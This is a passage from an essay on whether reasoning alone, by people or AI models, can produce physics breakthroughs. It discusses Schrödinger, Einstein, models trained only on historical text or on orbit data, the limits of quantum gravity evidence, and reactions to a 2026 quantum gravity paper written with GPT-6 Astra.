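For the electron in a hydrogen atom, Schrödinger's equation has solutions that fade far from the nucleus only at the energies −13.6/*n*² electronvolts, with *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Niels Bohr had obtained these levels in 1913 by imposing a special rule on the electron's orbit. Schrödinger got them without the rule, though he needed help with the mathematics from his colleague Hermann Weyl.

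Schrödinger had first tried an equation that respected special relativity, but it gave the wrong fine details of hydrogen's spectrum, so he returned to the simpler one. As Einstein had with Mercury, he learned from a wrong number, and he could check each attempt against spectra that others had already measured very precisely. Much was still undone after that month. He did not publish the equation for how a wave changes in time until that summer, when Max Born also proposed that the wave gives probabilities. Werner Heisenberg had reached an equivalent theory by another route in 1925. Two people reaching the theory within a year suggests that the ingredients were ready, after twenty-five years of work that began with Max Planck.

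Einstein also had a very productive month in November 1915, eight years after he started. Both cases show that the last stage of a great discovery can take about a month when the necessary ideas already exist and there are good data to check against. The deadline in "Class Project" is reasonable if the students are as close to a solution as Schrödinger was in November 1925, but neither history suggests that a month would be enough if they are only starting, as Einstein was in 1907.

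### Models trained on old text

Each of these discoveries happened only once, so nobody can tell from the record how much depended on luck or on the person. An AI trained only on older text would in principle allow a second attempt. According to the Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the Einstein test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The test would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and check whether it finds general relativity. The model would start with a large hint, because Einstein had already published his idea about acceleration and gravity by then.

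Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something harder, with a model trained only on text written before 1900. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, followed by further training on physics books. Hla then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to get the model to reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics evaluation, and a later one did better. Zhang reports that one of the model's answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But the model mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of its sources without following the physics. Hla also gave it Einstein's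 elevator thought experiment, a hint that Einstein had to come up with himself.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest model of this kind as of April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test because books from the 1920s explain general relativity, but researchers could test it on later ideas, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. So far its makers have tested simpler abilities. Given a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades after its training texts, talkie can write one-line programs or make small changes to the examples. Its best-known success was changing a plus sign to a minus to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it.

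Talkie can also produce information that its training data should have excluded, including Franklin Roosevelt's presidency in 1936 and some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Wrongly dated documents and modern introductions to old books can get past the filters, and the team used present-day Claude models to train it in conversation. A few leaked sentences about curved spacetime would ruin an Einstein test. Errors in scanned text also make training less efficient. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Automatically correcting the errors raised this to about 70%.

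Failures by models like these are weak evidence that pre-1911 knowledge was not enough to find general relativity, because the models do poorly at much easier things. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would probably still be too weak to pass the test. The best models of 2026 are far better and could plausibly pass, but they were all trained on textbooks that explain relativity. A success would be much more informative than a failure, provided that nobody had leaked or hinted at the answer.

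### A model that knew only orbits

Sendhil Mullainathan's group at MIT and Harvard used simulated orbits instead of old books. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), they trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, 20 billion tokens in all. It predicted the positions of planets in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions.

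Newton's force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Across five samples, each containing many solar systems, the search found five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

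Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the model handled space. It had chopped each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. They gave their own models continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With a long memory of past positions, a model learned to fit ellipses, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When the researchers cut the memory down to the immediate past, its internal workings came to represent Newton's forces. Two positions are enough in principle, because over a short time step Δ*t*

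next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²,

and under Newton's law the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now.

This illustrates, on a small scale, Yudkowsky's point about the character of physical law. The first model did not learn Newton's law from billions of tokens of orbits, and a general assumption about what laws are like helped a later model learn it. But the researchers chose that assumption knowing which law they wanted the model to learn. A model trained only on orbits has no other laws from which to learn such an assumption, so its failure is not evidence against Yudkowsky's account of Einstein.

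### Induction over data or over laws

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks induction can't explain the discovery of general relativity, because there was too little data. Newton's theory fitted nearly everything, so a program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. It would sooner have explained Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, as did the astronomers who searched for one they named Vulcan. Zahavy thinks Einstein used abduction, which means inventing a new explanation for a surprising fact, and that he did it by imagining physical situations such as falling. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but considers such models "structurally incapable" of coming up with those assumptions.

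Yudkowsky had an answer to the first part in 2008: Einstein was generalizing from other physical laws, which had plenty of evidence. Zahavy considers a similar reply, that Einstein was simplifying physics by unifying inertia and gravity, and responds that the simplicity became apparent only afterwards. Along the way, Einstein abandoned tensors and tried wrong equations, and curved geometry made things more complicated before it made them simpler. This is a good objection to any search that has to improve at every step, but it doesn't apply to an ideal reasoner, which compares finished theories.

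Zahavy's account is also closer to Yudkowsky's than it looks. Zahavy agrees that Einstein started from a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts across a distance, and electromagnetism, which works through fields. Zahavy classes modelling a theory of gravity on electromagnetism as deduction, whereas Yudkowsky would call it learning from other laws. They differ more over whether a machine trained on text could pick the right principles, and "structurally incapable" is a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. In May 2026 an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan regards this as real conceptual progress because the AI introduced small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the literature.

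### Einstein as a precedent for "deep knowledge"

Einstein came up again in late 2021, when Yudkowsky and other researchers argued at length about whether people could keep advanced AI under control. Yudkowsky claimed to know in broad terms why most proposals would fail, without having to test each one. A sympathetic essay on LessWrong that December called this "deep knowledge". A physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without looking at the gears, because conservation of energy rules out the whole class. Einstein was the essay's main example of someone who had used such constraints to find the truth.

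A reader, citing Aaronson's correction, wrote that Einstein had reasoned his way from a large set of hypotheses to a small one, but not to the right answer. Physics also has a lot of readily available evidence. If a theory of gravity implies that things fall away from each other, its inventor knows at once that something is wrong. Research on AI safety has much less of this kind of evidence. The essay's author agreed that Yudkowsky had probably overstated the case, but replied that nobody finds the right theory among millions by checking a couple of numbers unless they have already ruled out nearly all the others.

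That reply is right about Einstein, and the rough count of bits for Mercury is consistent with it. But the reply gives less support to trusting deep knowledge in a new field. In 1913 Einstein's belief that space is flat in a weak static field, and then the hole argument, must have seemed to him as certain as the principle that acceleration mimics gravity. Like that principle, both ideas ruled out whole classes of theories, including one that contained the right theory.

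## Whether existing evidence is enough for a theory of quantum gravity

Physicists already have a quantum theory of gravity that works at every energy they can reach. It treats gravity as a field like electromagnetism, carried by particles called gravitons, and it makes definite predictions. In the 1990s John Donoghue showed how to calculate the largest quantum correction to Newton's law. Later work put it at

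(41/10π) × *Għ* ÷ (*c*³*r*²)

as a fraction of the ordinary gravitational energy of two masses a distance *r* apart. At the width of a proton, about 10⁻¹⁵ metres, that is about 3 parts in 10⁴⁰, which nobody can measure.

The theory fails at high energies. In electromagnetism the strength of the force is a pure number, about 1/137. Calculations there also produce infinities, but they only ever affect quantities already in the theory, such as the electron's mass and charge, so a few measurements deal with all of them. Newton's constant is not a pure number, and the strength of gravity between particles of energy *E* grows roughly as (*E*/*E*ₚ)². Here *E*ₚ = √(*ħc*⁵/*G*) is the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV. (One GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton.)

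Each further step of the approximation brings in another factor of (*E*/*E*ₚ)² and new kinds of infinity. Physicists have to absorb these infinities by adding new terms to the theory, each with a constant that only experiment can supply. Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman found in 1974 that gravity without matter avoids this problem at the first step, but Marc Goroff and Augusto Sagnotti found in 1985 that the problem appears at the second. The extra constants hardly affect predictions far below the Planck energy, because they multiply tiny numbers. Near the Planck energy they all matter, so physicists would need infinitely many measurements before they could predict anything.

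### The missing data

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva collides protons at about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV, where (*E*/*E*ₚ)² is about 10⁻³⁰ (*E*ₚ is the Planck energy). A ring that reached the Planck energy with the same magnets would be about 2,500 light-years around. If two theories differ only by effects of about 10⁻³⁰, they give every collider result practically the same probability, so the result provides practically no evidence for one over the other.

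Some effects of quantum gravity could build up over long distances. If the speed of light changed with a photon's energy in proportion to *E*/*E*ₚ, a 31 GeV photon from a gamma-ray burst in May 2009 should have arrived about a second late after travelling for seven billion years. The Fermi space telescope recorded it less than a second after the burst began, and a brighter burst in 2022 gave a limit on any such change in speed that was several times stricter. Some physicists had expected a delay from loop quantum gravity, string theory's best-known rival, but the theory doesn't clearly predict one, so these observations don't rule it out.

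In 2017 Sougato Bose's group, and separately Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed a laboratory test. In Bose's version, experimenters put two tiny diamonds of 10⁻¹⁴ kilograms each into a combination of two places and let them fall side by side for 2.5 seconds. They then check whether gravity has entangled them, meaning that neither diamond has a quantum state of its own any more. Where the diamonds pass closest, *d* = 0.2 millimetres apart, gravity shifts the phase of their joint state by

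*Gm*²*t* ÷ (*ħd*) ≈ 0.8 radians,

which is large enough to detect. The hard part is keeping anything so heavy in two places at once. Entanglement would count against theories in which gravity stays classical, such as the one Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London has developed. But string theory and the low-energy theory of gravitons predict the same entanglement, so this experiment could not choose between them.

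In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He was not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. titotal made a similar complaint about the falling apple. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, adds that a perfectly consistent theory can describe a universe that isn't ours.

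Many string theorists would reply that the existing evidence is stronger than it looks, because the right theory must also be consistent at every energy. In 2014 Juan Maldacena and three colleagues studied one way of modifying how gravitons interact. They found that it allows signals to travel faster than light unless the theory also contains an infinite series of heavier particles with higher and higher spin, as string theory does. If physicists can eventually use arguments like this to rule out every theory but one, then the existing evidence is enough, and more intelligence would help.

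Nobody has shown that only one theory fits the existing evidence. Physicists often estimate that string theory alone has around 10⁵⁰⁰ possible ground states, each with different particles and forces. Identifying ours would take about 1,660 bits. If physicists knew all of the 25 or so constants of particle physics to ten digits, which they don't, those would supply about 830 bits. The class could reasonably hand in string theory without saying which ground state we live in, but it would then have few predictions to support the theory.

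### Four of the five proposals

Physicists had already explored all five of the students' proposals by 2008. Taji would stop whenever the work began to look like string theory, which replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings. In 1974 physicists realised that one of the vibrations behaves exactly like a graviton. The usual infinities don't appear when strings collide, because strings join and split over a small region instead of at a point. However, the theory requires extra dimensions of space and lacks testable predictions.

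Mitchell Porter defended string theory in the comments on Yudkowsky's story. Strings naturally produce particles with the spins we see in nature, and they let physicists calculate how gravitons scatter, which earlier theories could not do. He suspected that gravity can be quantized only as part of a larger set of fields with special properties. But he also explained that string theory might resemble our world only because it contains so many structures. The Monster, an enormous mathematical group, contains so many smaller groups that finding a familiar one inside it proves little. He also bet that the Large Hadron Collider would find something other than the Higgs boson, and lost in 2012. The collider has found no extra dimensions either, though string theory doesn't fix the energy at which they should appear.

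Taji also suspected that physicists had misunderstood decoherence. In 1981, Don Page and C. D. Geilker tested a related idea, that gravity is classical and responds to the average of all the branches of a quantum state. If that were true, people in a many-worlds universe would feel the pull of masses in other branches. Page and Geilker used radioactive decays to decide where to place lead weights, and their balance responded only to where the weights actually were.

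Much of the research on quantum gravity tries to get rid of the infinities, as Hiriwa demands. In loop quantum gravity, areas come in discrete steps, so there are no arbitrarily short distances to produce infinities. Steven Weinberg suggested in the 1970s that the infinitely many constants might all approach fixed values at high energies, so that only a few would need measuring. In 2009 Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich used this idea to predict a Higgs mass of about 126 GeV, and experiments at the collider later measured 125 GeV. Ideas about quantum gravity rarely yield correct numerical predictions. But the prediction also assumes that no new particles affect the result below the Planck energy, and other arguments give similar masses.

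Yin wanted to eliminate time from the equations, which John Wheeler and Bryce DeWitt had done by 1967. Their equation is

*Ĥ*Ψ = 0,

where Ψ is the quantum state of the whole universe and *Ĥ* is its energy operator. Nothing in it changes with time. The difficulty since then has been getting time back. Page and William Wootters proposed in 1983 that one part of the universe could serve as a clock for the rest, and in 2022 Edward Witten and three colleagues showed that including an observer with a clock makes it possible to define the observables of a region in an expanding universe. Sivaramakrishnan (2025), in *Observer Time from Causality in Perturbative Quantum Gravity*, still considers it unclear whether an observable time exists in quantum gravity even in principle.

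Styrlyn wanted to describe quantum states locally. Quantum field theory already assigns measurable quantities to each region of space, and in 2000 David Deutsch and Patrick Hayden found a local description even of entangled systems. Gravity makes a local description harder because, as Einstein learned from the hole argument, a point has no identity apart from the fields around it. Much research since 2008 has gone in the opposite direction. Mark Van Raamsdonk argued in 2010 that removing the entanglement between two regions would pull the space between them apart. If so, the curvature that Styrlyn thinks of as local depends on nonlocal entanglement.

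### Brennan's question

Brennan asks why the energy that makes a quantum state rotate is the same energy that curves spacetime. Jake_NB replied in the comments that this is common knowledge, since energy generates shifts in time in both theories. In quantum mechanics, a state of energy *E* picks up a factor of e^(−*iEt*/*ħ*) over a time *t*, so energy is the rate at which its phase turns. In general relativity, gravity changes how much time passes. Where the gravitational potential is Φ, which is negative near a mass, a clock runs at 1 + Φ/*c*² times the rate of a distant one. The phase therefore turns at the rate

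(*E*/*ħ*) × (1 + Φ/*c*²) = *E*/*ħ* + (*E*/*c*²)Φ/*ħ*.

The last term is exactly what the gravitational energy of a mass *E*/*c*² would contribute in Newton's theory, so the slowing of time and the gravitational energy are the same thing. In 1975 Roberto Colella, Albert Overhauser and Samuel Werner confirmed the size of this term by splitting a beam of neutrons, sending one half along a slightly higher path, and measuring the phase difference between the two halves.

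Another commenter, steven, pointed out that being pulled by gravity and producing it are different properties. In general relativity, both follow from the same part of the theory, which connects matter to spacetime. Physicists define the energy density that curves spacetime by how this part changes when the local rate of time changes, so the energy that curves spacetime is again the energy that generates shifts in time.

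A commenter named Leah gave a second answer, from particle physics. Quantum field theory allows only one kind of massless particle with spin 2, she wrote, and it is the graviton. Weinberg worked out much of the reason in 1964. Suppose that some particles collide and emit a graviton of very low energy, and that particle *n* interacts with gravitons at strength *gₙ*. If *pₙ* stands for the particle's energy and momentum, all observers can agree on the probability of this event only if

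sum of *gₙpₙ* before the collision = sum of *gₙpₙ* after it.

Energy and momentum are conserved, so the sums of *pₙ* alone must also match. Because particles can scatter at many different angles, both rules can always hold only if *gₙ* is the same for every particle. Gravity must therefore act on all energy and momentum equally.

Gravitons carry energy too, so they must also act on each other. Stanley Deser showed in 1970 that adding this self-interaction consistently leads to Einstein's full equations. Suraj Gupta and Robert Kraichnan had published similar ideas in the 1950s. Leah probably meant this work when she wrote that physicists had rediscovered general relativity by accident, but Gupta and Kraichnan were doing it deliberately. Thanu Padmanabhan objected in 2004 that Deser's derivation needs extra assumptions, and Deser disputed this. Either way, the result is the theory in which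 Goroff and Sagnotti found infinities, so even a complete answer to Brennan's question would not give the class a theory of quantum gravity.

In the story, Taji almost finds Weinberg's argument when he wonders whether an exception to the equality would violate a conservation law. Hiriwa interrupts him, though the argument from time comes close to the unified view she wants. If the class ignored Eld science, as she advises, it would miss both answers. Styrlyn's remark that their quantum physics is about the joint positions of particles suggests that nobody has taught them quantum field theory, which was about eighty years old when Yudkowsky wrote the story.

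The students came up with five real lines of research in five minutes, but none was new, and the published record also contains failures that would take a long time to repeat. Goroff and Sagnotti needed a computer to find the infinity at the second step, and a class that ignored their result could easily spend its month on a theory that looks fine at the first. Setting aside old assumptions may help with finding hypotheses, but ignoring old calculations would discard some of the little evidence available.

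### A theory written with GPT-6 Astra

On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a much more serious attempt at the class's assignment. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in four dimensions that does not assume a background spacetime. Chandrasekaran works at Stanford and was one of Witten's co-authors in 2022. He is also on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026).

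The paper starts from a causal diamond, a region of spacetime bounded by two light cones that meet at a corner. General relativity restricts what the gravitational field can be on the boundary, and on light cones these restrictions are simple enough to solve exactly. Solving them leaves the data for the two polarizations of gravitational waves, plus some data at the corner. Chandrasekaran turns these data into quantum operators, builds a space of states for them, and joins neighbouring regions by summing over the states on their shared boundary. The claimed results include finite sums, a finite number of states for a region of limited size, the standard formula for the entropy of black holes, and Einstein's equations at low energies with their first quantum correction. The theory covers only gravity without matter.

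One of the paper's examples would please Hiriwa. It concerns pairs of gravitons that appear and disappear in waves numbered *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with shorter wavelengths at higher *k*. Their total contribution is proportional to

sum over *k* of e^(−2*ik*/*s*) ÷ *k*²,

where 1/*s* is proportional to Newton's constant. The terms shrink as 1/*k*², so the sum is finite. But if one first expands the exponential in powers of Newton's constant, as physicists usually do, the second term becomes a sum of 1/*k*, which grows without limit. The infinity comes entirely from the order of the steps. However, Chandrasekaran chose the quantum state and the phases for this example, and it is not the graviton scattering in which Goroff and Sagnotti found their infinity.

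The paper's general proof that the sums are finite uses an inequality that holds in any quantum theory whose evolution preserves total probability. The proof therefore depends on the claim that such an evolution exists and describes gravity.

Several of the calculations and proofs came from exchanges with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra "over the course of many months". The exchanges used about 400 million tokens, or perhaps 300 million words, although the model may have read some of that text more than once. Saying that many words aloud at 150 a minute would take two million minutes, about fourteen times the waking minutes that five students have in a month.

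Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, calls this the work of a serious physicist but thinks it comes nowhere near a quantum theory of gravity. He accepts the classical part. His main objection is that solving the restrictions first and quantizing afterwards can be done in different ways, which will almost certainly give different quantum theories, and that the paper doesn't check the result against the alternative of quantizing first. He also argues that

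- the paper calculates black hole entropy without counting the underlying states, and its proof that a region has finitely many states assumes what it sets out to show;
- it assumes the central symmetry of general relativity, under which only relations between events matter and coordinates don't, without showing that a theory with this symmetry exists;
- its derivation of Einstein's equations relies on an energy operator that it never constructs.

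In the last appendix, Chandrasekaran claims to verify the paper's axioms, but the verification relies on the number of states being finite. If Oppenheim is right that the proof of finiteness is circular, the verification fails too.

Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this approach. They found 21, and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes six away and doesn't mention the other seven. He says he has not checked all of their work, and he has a rival theory of his own, but his three specific objections don't depend on either. *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a post on the physics blog atdotde whose author had also discussed the paper with Claude, concludes that important issues remain.

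Zhang relays other reactions from Business Insider. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, saw no substantial progress. Farmer found that some of the ideas overlapped with earlier research and that the paper made no new testable predictions. The theoretical physicist Nirmalya Kajuri thought the paper made some progress without solving the problem, but doubted that a similar paper would have attracted so much attention before AI.

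### Calculations, proofs and theories

GPT-6 Astra is extremely good at physics problems with definite answers. For the benchmark *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would take a leading expert about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the best models solved about 60% in September. GPT-6 Astra then appeared to solve nearly 90%. When the organisers showed it the official answers to the rest, it found subtle errors in them, and its corrected score was 49 out of 50. Each correct answer cost less than $3 on average.

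Other calculations have sped up just as much. A Turkish physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had recreated the core of his doctoral thesis in ten hours. The thesis had taken him a year and 500 pages of work by hand. In March, OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) announced that GPT-5.2 Pro had helped researchers show that a class of graviton interactions, long assumed to vanish, can occur under certain conditions.

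In all these cases, somebody had already specified the theory and the question. Suvrat Raju, who helped create *TheoPhysEval*, told Kagan-Kans that there will be no second version, because the remaining questions are open research and nobody has an answer key for them.

A mathematical proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated axioms, and a program such as Lean can check every step without any information about the world. This is how mathematicians could be certain of the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release. Oppenheim regrets that physics has nothing like Lean. Lean could partly fill this gap by checking whether a causal diamond has finitely many states in Chandrasekaran's theory, once somebody stated the theory precisely enough, but no proof can show that our universe obeys the theory's axioms.

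Physicists who work on quantum gravity mostly check their theories against other theories. For example, they trust the formula for black hole entropy in Oppenheim's first objection because several different arguments lead to it, but nobody has tested it by measurement. A black hole as heavy as the Sun should have a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero, and the radiation left over from the Big Bang, at 2.7 degrees, would drown out its glow.
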